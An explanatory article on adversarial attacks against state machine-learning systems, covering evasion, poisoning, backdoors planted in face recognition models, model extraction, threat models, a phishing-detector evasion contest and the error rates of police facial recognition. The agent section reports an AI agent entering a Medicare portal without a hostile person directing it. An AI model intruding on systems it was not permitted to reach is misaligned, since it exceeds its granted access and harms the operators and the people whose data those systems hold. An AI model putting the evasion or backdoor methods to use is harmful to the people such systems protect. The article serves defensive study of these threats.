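# Securing machine learning in national security and law enforcement: facial recognition, crisis prediction and autonomous fleets

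## How machine-learning systems are attacked and how a threat model describes the attacker

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect data, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit that data. The finished model then produces outputs for new inputs. States use such models to recognise faces, watch crowds, forecast unrest, run power grids and steer fleets of vehicles and drones. Some of the people these models are used on have strong reasons to want them to fail, such as a fugitive trying to avoid recognition by a camera or a tank crew hoping a drone will mistake their tank for something else.

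Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people cause such failures and how others can prevent them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, provides the field's reference vocabulary and a taxonomy of known attacks. The taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of the models, so it excludes ordinary hacking and plain inaccuracy. A state system can fail in all three ways, and the failures may look alike from the outside. A stolen password, a doctored image and a poor camera can each lead to the wrong man being detained.

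### One system, step by step

A railway-station camera that compares passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find works through the same steps as other machine-learning systems. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes these steps. Someone collects and stores data, trains a model on it and deploys the model inside a larger system. The model then turns new inputs into outputs, a person may accept or reject each output, and an action follows. An attacker can interfere at almost any of these steps.

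The developer of a facial recognition system needs many photographs of faces, and some may come from public websites, where other people control what each link leads to. Anyone who controls a few of those pages can therefore influence a little of what the model learns. The photographs must also be labelled with names. This is slow work, and Marcus Comiter warned in the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* that armed forces may give it to non-experts and outside contractors, which makes oversight hard. Training uses code, software libraries and often a rented computer, so the developer also relies on whoever owns them. The trained model is a file, which a thief can copy and an intruder can replace with a bad one, even if the training data was clean.

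The station camera supplies the model's input. In a presentation attack, a passer-by changes what the camera sees by wearing a mask or holding up a printed face. In an injection attack, someone with access to the cable or the software replaces the camera's pictures before they reach the model. The model outputs a similarity score, and the system raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Anyone who can move that threshold or add a name to the watchlist can change the result without altering the model.

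An officer then looks at the alert and decides whether to stop the person. Lohn counts the human as a defence, since a person may notice a strange input or overrule an abnormal decision. But attackers can also manipulate the human. Comiter describes an attack that makes a security system report stray cats and blowing trees as intruders until the operators stop trusting it and switch it off, so that the real intruder can enter.

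Whether a false output does harm depends on what other information the system has. In Lohn's example, a sticker makes a driverless car read a stop sign as a 45 mph limit, yet the car may still stop because its laser detects the crossing traffic. The station camera has no laser, so catching a false output depends on what, if anything, the officer checks.

### The attack classes

Evasion means changing what a trained model is shown so that it gives a wrong output. When the attacker works out the change by calculation, the altered input is an adversarial example. In the classic version the attacker takes an input *x* that the model *f* reads correctly and looks for the smallest change *δ* that produces a chosen wrong answer *t*:

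minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

An attacker who has a copy of the model can do this search quickly, because the model's gradient (how much the output shifts as each pixel shifts) shows which small changes matter most. Lohn tried it on a photograph of a Georgetown University building that a common image classifier had labelled a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After changes that a viewer could hardly see, the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. Each version of the attack took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. However, Lohn had an exact copy of the model and gave it a digital file. A pattern that has to work through a camera must also survive distance, angle and poor light. Researchers have achieved this with printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier.

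Attackers can evade a system without any calculation, though. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an identity-checking company that several US state agencies used for unemployment claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of somebody else.

Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. If a facial recognition door is meant to open for Alice but not for Bob, Bob can get in by adding his own photographs to the training folder labelled "Alice". Poisoning can also degrade the whole model, but that is easier to catch because the usual accuracy figures drop. Vassilev and colleagues found only a few documented cases outside the laboratory, since the attacker needs some control over training. In one, attackers sent millions of emails to shift what Google's Gmail filter treated as spam.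 In all the cases the researchers list, the operators kept updating their models with material from the public. Any state system that keeps learning from what it observes is vulnerable in the same way.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and triggers with a chosen signal. In the first published demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images. The resulting classifier gave the label they had chosen whenever the patch appeared. Others have since planted backdoors in face recognition models, using sunglasses and earrings as the signal. A buyer who tests such a model on ordinary photographs sees nothing wrong, because the signal does not appear in the test.

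In two further classes of attack, the attacker seeks information. One is model extraction, in which the attacker records enough inputs and outputs to build a working imitation of the model, for instance by sending pictures to a commercial recognition service and training a new model on the replies. How practical this is depends on how close the copy must be. Vassilev and colleagues cite results that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally infeasible in general, but Lohn writes that a few hundred or a few thousand observations can be enough to determine how a model works. Both can be true, because an attacker who only wants to rehearse an evasion attack can use a rough imitation.

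In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Training lowers a model's error on its training examples, so in the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that a record was among them if the model's error on it falls below a fixed threshold. Lohn gives the example of a diagnostic service that is noticeably more confident about John Doe, whose medical history was used to train it, than about Jane Doe, who has similar symptoms. If an agency had trained a model on photographs of its informants, the same attack could expose their identities. In a related attack, model inversion, the attacker starts with a name and adjusts a random image until the model classifies it as that person's face.

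All of these attacks are easier when the attacker knows more about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its structure and training data, as an army might after recovering a crashed drone. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and observe the replies, as a customer of an online service does. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Even black-box attacks can be practical. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent evasion techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attack designed against a substitute model also often works on the real one. Lohn notes that the image of a building that was misclassified as a triceratops would probably fool other classifiers too, though getting them all to answer "triceratops" would be harder.

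### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can access. Calling a system "secure" is meaningless without one, because every system is secure against some attackers.

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Vassilev and colleagues divide goals into breaking availability (the system stops being useful), violating integrity (it gives the answers the attacker wants) and compromising privacy (it leaks its data or its design). Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the system fully, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing about it. Capability covers whether the attacker can control the training data, its labels, the model, the inputs at the time of use or the source code, and whether the attacker can send queries.

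The NIST taxonomy has no separate heading for the money, effort and risk an attack involves, but these determine which attacks people attempt. They are also the part that writers most easily get wrong. Comiter put the price of sabotaging a road junction at $1.50 for tape, which leaves out the work of learning which model the cars use, finding a pattern that works on it, and checking that the pattern still works from a moving car in the rain. Estimates for black-box attacks can make the same mistake. Sending a thousand queries to a web service costs little, but walking past a police camera a thousand times would probably attract police attention. Attackers will also use an easier method if it works. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get past ID.me.

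The fugitive and a foreign intelligence service might both attack the station camera, and each needs a separate threat model. The fugitive wants the system to fail to recognize him. He knows nothing about the software, controls only his own appearance and can afford little more than a hat. The intelligence service may want to know who is on the watchlist, or to keep its own officers from setting off an alert. It can buy the same product and study it for a year, and it may be able to recruit a technician, a risk that testing the camera against disguises does not measure.

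### What changes when the user is a state

People rarely choose the state systems they are subject to. A pedestrian cannot opt out of a street camera the way a phone owner can use a passcode instead of face unlock, so a person who evades a state system may have done nothing wrong. Comiter's Belfer Center report gives the example of Xinjiang, where China uses face recognition to track Uighur Muslims. The same specially patterned glasses could hide a kidnapper from the police or a Uighur from persecution, so Comiter calls attacks on these systems "dual use". A threat model that always treats the operator as the victim therefore leaves out some of the people who most need protection.

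The opponents are also different. Foreign intelligence services can hack systems, recruit agents and wait for an opportunity. Armies lose equipment in the field, and an enemy who captures a drone also gets any model running on it. Insiders matter more than the research literature on attacks such as adversarial stickers might suggest. Employees, contractors and suppliers routinely have three capabilities on the NIST list that outsiders struggle to get: control of training data, the model and source code. Vassilev and colleagues also cite theoretical work on backdoors that no inspection of the model could reveal. If these prove practical, vetting the people who build a model would matter even more.

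Police forces are in a weaker position than armies to secure machine-learning systems. Comiter observed that most of them buy finished products from various private companies, are too small to demand strict security from those companies, and often store data on systems well below military standards.

Keeping the model and its data secret denies attackers white-box access, and Comiter recommends it for critical uses. Lohn notes that putting a model on a classified server, where only cleared analysts see its outputs, limits the risk of theft but also restricts what the model can be used for. Secrecy also keeps out friendly researchers who could find weaknesses. Vassilev and colleagues describe many published defences that looked strong until other researchers designed attacks specifically for them; one team got around 13. A classified defence may be just as weak, but far fewer people can test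 it, so the most patient and best-funded opponent may be the first to do so properly.

### Early lists of the exposed uses

Soon after the US Department of Defense set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, Comiter made one of the early attempts to identify the parts of society most at risk. He named the online filters that remove illegal content, the military, law enforcement, human tasks that companies were handing over to AI (such as driving), and civil society. Lohn argued that the risk depends on the incentive to attack, which is small for a film recommender and large for a national security system. He expected attacks to become common.

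Both were forecasts, and the evidence behind them came mostly from laboratories. The one death that Comiter cited, of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, involved no attacker; he used it to show what an attack could look like. Even Wendt, at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, conceded in *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern* (2022) that there was still little evidence of open attacks exploiting most of these weaknesses. He wanted defences anyway, because attackers also had the advantage in the early years of spam and computer intrusion.

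Comiter proposed that anyone planning an AI system should first ask what value it adds, how easy it is to attack, what damage an attack would do, what would be lost by going without it, and what the alternatives are. These are sensible questions for a buyer, but they are less useful for comparing a face camera with a power grid, because "easy" and "damage" each cover several things.

### Five questions about exposure

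Adversarial exposure is the degree to which a system's use gives hostile people the motive, access and opportunity to make it fail or serve their purposes. It breaks down into questions with checkable answers.

1. Who can put inputs before the system? For a street camera, everyone who walks past. Good data security does not help much here. Comiter's example is a classifier that identifies enemy aircraft by their radar signatures: the enemy owns the aircraft, so it can build its own dataset, or change the signatures, without stealing anything.

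2. What does an attacker gain? A missed face may be worth a prison sentence to one person. Blinding a drone fleet may be worth a great deal to a government, and it will budget accordingly.

3. How many units fail together? Engineers speak of a common-mode failure when many units go wrong at once because they share a part, a model or a service. The Belfer Center report warns of such "monocultures" in commercial AI, and of military datasets so expensive to make that many programmes will reuse them, so that one theft or one act of poisoning reaches them all.

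4. How fast does a false output become action? A forecast of unrest can lie on an analyst's desk for a week, and somebody may doubt it. A vehicle at speed acts on its model's output before anyone can look.

5. Would anyone notice? Detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly in the first place, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, and a careful opponent will save a good attack for the day it matters. The direction of the error counts too. A false match produces a person who protests that the police have the wrong man, whereas a missed match produces nobody at all.

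## What research assumes about attackers and what attackers do

In *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models*, Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues (2020) at the consulting firm Accenture assumed that once a government has put a model into service, the "user is the adversary". This user sends inputs to the model through a programming interface and gets back a label, perhaps with a confidence score for every possible label. He cannot change the model's parameters because training is over, so the group set poisoning and backdoors aside.

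One of their examples is subsidised loans, which governments often deliver through commercial firms and brokers. A model may score the risk of each loan, and a dishonest broker can query it far more often than his work requires, learn its risk thresholds and use them to offer lower rates.

Their example of a guarded area fits badly. An agency uses a camera and a model to keep people out of a hazardous place, and a trespasser walks past holding a picture that stops the model from detecting him. He has no interface to query and receives no label, so he learns only whether a guard turns up. The group recommends watching the interface for suspicious queries, which might catch the broker but would miss the trespasser.

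The assumption also excludes attackers who aren't users. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues describe participants who supply the training data, a provider who trains and hosts the model, a developer who may be an outside contractor, and users. Their threat model treats only the users as possible attackers, although a contractor could plant a backdoor and a participant could poison the data. They also note that some systems keep learning from new data, which users can poison, as spammers tried to do with Gmail's filter. A short paper can reasonably limit its scope this way, but an agency that adopted the same threat model would test its web form without checking who built the model.

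### The rules of the laboratory game

Most academic work on evasion makes a further assumption, about what the attacker may do to the input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found much the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives an example *x* drawn at random from the data, with true label *y*, and may add a change *δ* whose size stays below a limit *ε*. He picks the change that does the most damage:

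*δ*\* = arg max *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) subject to ‖*δ*‖ < *ε*

Here *L* is the model's loss, which is high when the model is wrong. Researchers judge a defence by the share of test examples for which *f*(*x* + *δ*\*) ≠ *y*, and they call the model more "robust" when that share is lower.

Researchers usually justify the limit on the grounds that people won't notice a small change. Gilmer and his co-authors, most of them at Google Brain, looked for a real product or system whose attacker needed an altered input that nobody could tell from the original, but found no compelling example. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, but they can try a crude change when a subtle one fails.

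The standard example in this literature is a stop sign altered with a subtle pattern so that a self-driving car misreads it, but a saboteur could more easily knock the sign over. Computing the pattern takes expertise, and it may not work on the model the car uses. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in the wind, so car makers have to deal with missing signs even if nobody attacks them.

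Gilmer and colleagues also describe a case similar to the station camera in the previous section. A group of people banned from an area needs to get just one member inside. Cameras compare every visitor with a database of banned faces, and guards, who don't know the faces, watch for suspicious behaviour. Any member can wear any disguise, as long as they still look like a real person with a mostly uncovered face. They don't have to start from a given photograph and change it only slightly. If a guard also compares the visitor with the matched picture, a good prosthetic that fools both guard and software works better than patterned spectacles that fool only the software. Likewise, when an automatic reader gets a licence plate wrong, a person checks the photograph, so a pattern that only a machine misreads doesn't help the driver.

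Every model makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs, so the banned group could even walk in without trying to fool the cameras and hope that someone is missed. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack". If, for illustration, the cameras have a 5 percent chance of missing each of ten banned people, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Many of the defences in the review reduced errors on small calculated changes but increased errors on unaltered inputs, so they would raise this chance.

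A defence that scores well under the standard rules can still fail against simple changes that those rules exclude. In a small experiment, Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for recognising handwritten digits, which other researchers had failed to break within the permitted size of change. When they altered the background but left the digits plainly readable, the model got every image wrong. Drawing a line at a random angle across the digit also worked well. This required no knowledge of the model and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

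Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this and wrote a dissent into the paper. He argued that how often a model makes errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find those errors easily, repeat them at will and transfer them between models. His point is strongest for large state systems. A chance error lets one person past one camera once, but a pattern computed to work reliably on every camera of the same make could be very valuable to an intelligence service.

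### How much access outsiders have

Whether anyone can calculate such a pattern depends partly on access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with machine learning in industry. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, Twitter and practitioners' Slack groups between April and July 2023, and each participant answered an anonymous questionnaire about one project. The questions covered access within the company, for employees and clients, separately from access for third parties. The main access figures are for third parties.

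White-box evasion requires an outsider to have the model and be able to feed it inputs. Only 4.1 percent of respondents gave outsiders both, while 34.6 percent let outsiders feed inputs to their models. A quarter gave outsiders no access at all, and 6.6 percent left their training data open. The researchers then compared the answers with the assumptions in published attack papers.

| Attack | What the papers assumed | What respondents reported |
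|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 13 of 16 papers altered 10 to 30 percent of the training data | Fewer than 10.7 percent drew that share of their data from public sources |
| Black-box evasion | 8 of 11 papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries | 4.8 percent allowed a number of queries in that range |
| Backdoor | 12 of 32 papers covered a victim who fine-tunes somebody else's model | 48.1 percent fine-tuned a third party's model |

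Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker. The figures support this less strongly than the table suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. When the survey's answers are added up, about 24 percent of the systems would allow 1,000 queries and about 29 percent would allow 100. Practitioners tend to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, so halving the number an attack needs, a common aim in this research, makes little difference to how many systems are vulnerable.

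For poisoning, too, the more realistic worry is an attack on a smaller scale than most of the papers studied. Some respondents took more than half of their training data from public sources, so an attacker who needs a tenth of the data could find that much there. But he would have to control that tenth himself, and public sources have many different owners.

The finding on fine-tuning matters most for states. Fine-tuning means training someone else's model a little further on one's own data. If that model already contains a backdoor, the attacker doesn't need access to the data used for fine-tuning. Nearly half of the respondents had exposed themselves to this risk. Most police forces buy finished products, as the Belfer Center report observed, so they depend on their suppliers at least as heavily as organizations that fine-tune models. A respondent's knowledge of security was not measurably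 related to how much access outsiders got. Grosse and colleagues suspect that business models and the type of application determine this instead.

None of these figures measures government systems. The respondents worked in industry, over three quarters of their companies had headquarters in North America or Europe, and the listed fields include healthcare, cybersecurity and car making. The answers are also self-reports about channels that practitioners know of, so they don't cover attackers who break in, and the third-party figures exclude insiders by design. A state with many contractors and facing a hostile intelligence service therefore can't rely on the 4.1 percent figure for reassurance.

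In the industry survey, only 7.4 percent of respondents let outsiders submit inputs but gave them no outputs or other access. A pedestrian walking past a police camera is in roughly the same position. Grosse and colleagues point out that researchers know too little about attacks under these conditions, where attackers have to develop them on another model and hope they also work on the target.

### What attackers did in three cases

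Access limits what attackers can do. The fullest evidence of what they actually do comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration between academics and employees of Meta, Norton and the machine-learning security company Robust Intelligence. The title refers to the gradient, the quantity that lets an attacker calculate an adversarial example quickly.

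The first case is Facebook's defence against spam. Research papers typically assume that a spammer faces one classifier, which either blocks a post or lets it through. At Facebook, a post has to get past four layers. The first three check whether a script is doing the posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether the account behaves like a spammer's, for example by acting too fast. The fourth examines the content, and this is where Facebook mostly uses the deep-learning models that researchers like to attack. A spammer who fails does not know which layer stopped him. The system may ban him, ask him to prove that he is human, or take no immediate action, and it may treat the same post differently the next time. An attacker who sends thousands of variations of a post to learn about the content model will probably look like a script and get no further than the first layer.

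Few state systems can copy this arrangement in full. The operator of a street camera has no accounts to check and little history of a pedestrian's behaviour to examine, but an online benefits portal could copy most of the arrangement.

The second case is a direct search for adversarial examples in real use. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then examined data from a security company whose image-based detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 from the most imitated websites as uncertain, for human analysts to review. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these until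 they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion.

The attackers used simple tricks. Some changed the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurred its logo (23) or cropped the picture (20). Others left out the name or the logo, stretched elements of the page or misspelled "password". Phishers have used some of these methods for decades against software that reads text in images. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used gradients, though they concede that they could not rule this out without asking the attackers.

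The researchers looked only at pages the detector was unsure about, a weakness that deserves more attention than they gave it. A good adversarial example makes a model confident in a wrong answer, as with Lohn's triceratops, which had a confidence of 99.9 percent. A phishing page made with the same care could have passed as harmless and never reached an analyst. The 100 pages therefore show that crude methods are common among attacks that partly work, but not how often attackers used better ones.

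A phishing page has to deceive both the detector and a person, and blurring a logo to evade the detector might put the victim off. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues therefore studied how users perceive such pages. A fugitive has the same problem if a disguise fools the camera but draws the attention of a nearby officer.

The third case is a competition that companies in the field organised in 2021. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors but still looked the same on screen. The detectors returned a probability of phishing for every page submitted. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they had used.

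| Rank | Queries | What is known of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people, who finished on the last day |
| 2 | 343 | Was in the lead when the eventual winners changed their method |
| 3 | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries, which is the usual academic measure, but took the most time. They had planned to build a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries, but saw on the public leaderboard that a rival had needed only a few hundred. So they relied instead on their knowledge of how web pages work. The person in third place finished in less than a third of the winners' time. For an attacker who can send queries freely, the fourth team's method may well have been the best.

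### What Apruzzese and colleagues want changed

The same researchers reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 63 percent ran tests on images and only 5 percent on malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five experimented on a real machine-learning system. More than a quarter never mentioned the resources an attack or defence requires, and those that measured them counted queries or computing time but not human work.

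Researchers did not use even the basic terms consistently. One team used "white-box" for an attacker who knows the model but not its training data, while another called much the same attacker "gray-box". An official who reads that a product withstands black-box attacks needs to ask which parts of the system the supplier assumes are hidden from the attacker. These may be the model alone, or also the camera, the face-cropping software and the alert threshold.

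Apruzzese and colleagues argue that threat models should describe what the attacker knows about each component of the system and can do to it, and should estimate costs for both the attacker and the defender. They also argue that companies should work more closely with researchers, for instance by publishing outlines of their systems or paying for reports of weaknesses. Because only about half of the papers released their code, they call for researchers to do so in a culture that treats mistakes as something to learn from.

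The position on cost is the most useful to a government buyer, and also the most open to abuse. A defender should first roughly estimate how likely an attack is by weighing the attacker's gain against his cost. Multiplying that likelihood by the damage gives the risk, which the defender then compares with the price of a countermeasure. The arithmetic is sound, but the likelihood is a guess about someone else's budget, and an official who wants to save money can guess low. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) evaluated the security of a widely deployed software product. They reached a similar view of whole systems, and also found that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

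### Why few recorded attacks prove little about states

The evidence does not show that governments can ignore calculated attacks, even for now, because an empty incident record is weaker evidence of safety for states than for firms. An attack enters an incident database only if the operator notices the failure, traces it to a deliberate act and is willing to publish it. A bank usually hears about successful phishing because its customers lose money and complain, but a police force hears nothing when its camera misses a wanted man. An intelligence service that discovers an attack on one of its own systems has good reasons to keep it quiet, including that the attacker may not know the attack has been noticed.

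Grosse and colleagues offer another explanation, that attacks are few because outsiders have little access. This is plausible for the companies they surveyed, but less so for armies, which lose equipment to the enemy, and for agencies that buy products their opponents can also buy.

Criminals also have a different problem from hostile governments. In a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them, not calculating an adversarial example. That matters to a criminal who attacks thousands of targets every week and whose methods stop working once defenders recognise them. A government that wants to blind an enemy's drones on the first night of a war needs only one attack to work once, and it could easily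 afford to pay the winning team in the phishing contest for 42 days.

A richer attacker can afford more of every kind of attack, including the simple ones. A foreign intelligence service has no reason to hire mathematicians if a technician will sell it a password, so the cost argument also applies to governments, though the prices differ. Governments would probably calculate adversarial examples mainly where cheaper methods are unavailable, such as against a military system that has well-vetted staff and no network connection, once they have captured a working unit. The operators of such systems also publish the least information.

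Later work has not settled the matter. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) presents gradient attacks as impractical against software that looks for intruders in network traffic, because an intruder cannot see the model and the operator never meant outsiders to query it. The paper relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others for its claim that real cases are lacking, so it adds no new evidence about incidents. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), the researchers used gradients to attack a detector in commercial use, but conceded that a real adversary might try random changes and keep whichever worked best. That attacker would search in much the same way but with less guidance. The model's errors would therefore remain open to other kinds of search even if an operator could rule out gradient attacks.

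Apruzzese and colleagues ended a 2023 conference talk by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." They would like to see forensic methods that can determine from an altered input how someone made it. Until such methods work, a defender who finds a strange image in the logs may not know whether an attacker or a dirty lens caused it.

### AI agents as intruders

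AI agents are changing the price of ordinary attacks. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, runs software tools and reacts to the results with little human help. Agents that can break into computer systems replace some of the skilled labour that the phishing contest showed to be the main expense, and they can try many targets at once. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, included such abilities in its evaluations in 2026. Cheaper intrusion gives an attacker even less reason to fool a face recognition model when he could delete a name from its watchlist. However, an agent that can write intrusion software can also write the code for an adversarial example, so that kind of attack may become cheaper too.

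An AI agent can also now intrude on a system without a hostile person directing it, as an OpenAI agent did in June 2026 when it entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A threat model that starts from the attacker's motive does not cover this case. An agency still has to know what an outsider could reach and whether anyone would notice.

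## Facial recognition: from the camera to the arrest

Street cameras that recognise faces are among the easiest state systems for outsiders to reach. But most of the serious harm on the public record happened because police officers trusted a wrong match, usually when nobody was trying to deceive them.

### From a picture to a name

The software first finds the faces in a picture, a step called detection. It then aligns each face, rotating and scaling it until the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network converts the aligned face into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that police forces usually call a template. Engineers train the network to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people.

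To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, the system calculates a score, for example their cosine similarity:

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

If the score passes a threshold, the system reports a possible match. Manufacturers scale their scores differently, so a threshold of 55 on one product has no fixed relation to 0.6 on another. A score is also not a probability, so an "85 percent match" does not mean there is an 85 percent chance that the two pictures show the same person.

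An operator then looks at both pictures, and an officer may stop or later arrest the person. A failure early in this chain leaves little trace. If the software doesn't detect a face, it makes no comparison and the operator sees nothing.

States use facial recognition in several ways. One is the identity check, which compares a person's face with a single photograph to test whether they are who they claim to be. McAfee's *Dopple-ganging up on Facial Recognition Systems* describes how this works at an airport, where a camera photographs the traveller and a service compares the result with a picture it already holds.

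A live watchlist search compares each passer-by, who has not claimed any identity, with everyone on a list. British police forces usually compile a list for each deployment and then discard it, according to LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses a list of about 17,000 people, mostly photographed in custody, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

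A retrospective search starts with a picture the police already have, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software looks for the same face in a large collection of photographs. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Britain's Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs.

UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* describes a handheld version that the Met is also trying out. An officer photographs one person with a police phone and searches the custody pictures for a match. The search covers many pictures, as in a retrospective search, but the person is present, so the officer can take a better photograph.

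### The arithmetic of false alerts

The false match rate *f* is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts. Someone who isn't on a watchlist of *N* people has to get through *N* comparisons without a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of a false alert is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

which is close to *Nf* when *Nf* is small. The figures below are illustrative. They assume a watchlist of 10,000 people, 100,000 passers-by who are not on it, and 18 wanted people whom the system flags correctly.

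| False match rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | About 995 | About 2 percent |
| 1 in 100 million | About 10 | About 64 percent |

An officer who relied on a facial recognition system with an error rate of one in a million would stop about 55 innocent people for every wanted one. The same system could work well at a passport gate, where it makes one comparison per traveller.

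The most detailed recent test of a live system is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The ordinary crowds included 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, who walked past the cameras about ten times each. The laboratory ran the video against 180,000 custody photographs, with and without the volunteers' pictures, and estimated the results for a shorter list.

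| Threshold | Listed people found | False alerts in the test | Expected rate with 18,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8 percent | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7 percent | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3 percent | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7 percent | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1 percent | 0 | Below 1 in 20,000 |

Some police deployments have used a threshold of 55. The expected rate at that setting is roughly one false match in 100 million comparisons, the better of the two illustrative cases. However, this estimate rests on only seven false alerts, all caused by three people. The formula treats every comparison as independent, but someone who resembles a person on the list may set off an alert every time he passes, so a commuter could be questioned every week.

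The 89 percent figure is also a favourable estimate of the share of wanted people a camera would catch. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were taken on the day they walked past the camera, whereas a real custody picture may be years old. Organisers told the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached. They could wear hats and sunglasses, and several did because the weather was sunny, but none had a reason to hide.

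At a threshold of 50, Black women had the highest false alert rate, while White women had no false alerts. The laboratory expected a rate of about 1 in 375 for Black women with a list of 18,000, whereas guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests staying below 1 in 1,000. The laboratory judged the system "equitable" at 55 because the differences there were not statistically significant, but it acknowledged that seven alerts were too few to reveal a difference. Its verdict therefore does not give a buyer evidence that the error rates are equal.

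### What police deployments have produced

The Met's figures look much better than the laboratory's. Reuters reported that the Met's cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and produced 10 false alerts in the 12 months to September 2025. At the rate the laboratory measured for Corsight with a list of 17,000, that many scans would have produced about 500 false alerts. The Met has used different software, from the Japanese company NEC. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge noted that an earlier National Physical Laboratory test had found very few false positives for the Met's system at a threshold of 0.6 or above. Differences in software and settings could explain much of the gap, but the Met also counts its own errors.

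People use "false alert rate" for two different rates. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported the Met's rate of 0.0003 percent, which is false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. The South East Londoner used deployment records to calculate false alerts as a share of all alerts, and found that this rate fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025. An officer deciding whether to believe an alert needs the second rate.

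Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met called the sample very small and said that demographic imbalances were not statistically significant. Statistical significance depends partly on the share of passers-by who were Black. If that share was 40 percent, an assumed figure, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve Black people by chance only about 1 percent of the time; if it was 50 percent, this would happen about 5 percent of the time. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because false matches tend to occur between people who look alike. Ten alerts are too few to measure the disparity, but the small sample does not justify dismissing it.

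Arrests depend heavily on where the cameras stand and who is on the watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the force's arrests for the year. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) gives figures for a Croydon pilot with cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* covers a trial in Western Australia and the British Transport Police, who patrol the railways.

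| Deployment | Faces scanned or people passing | Arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 962 |
| Met, Croydon pilot | More than 470,000 | 173 |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | More than 500,000 | 0 |
| Western Australia, first three months | More than 900,000 | 79 |

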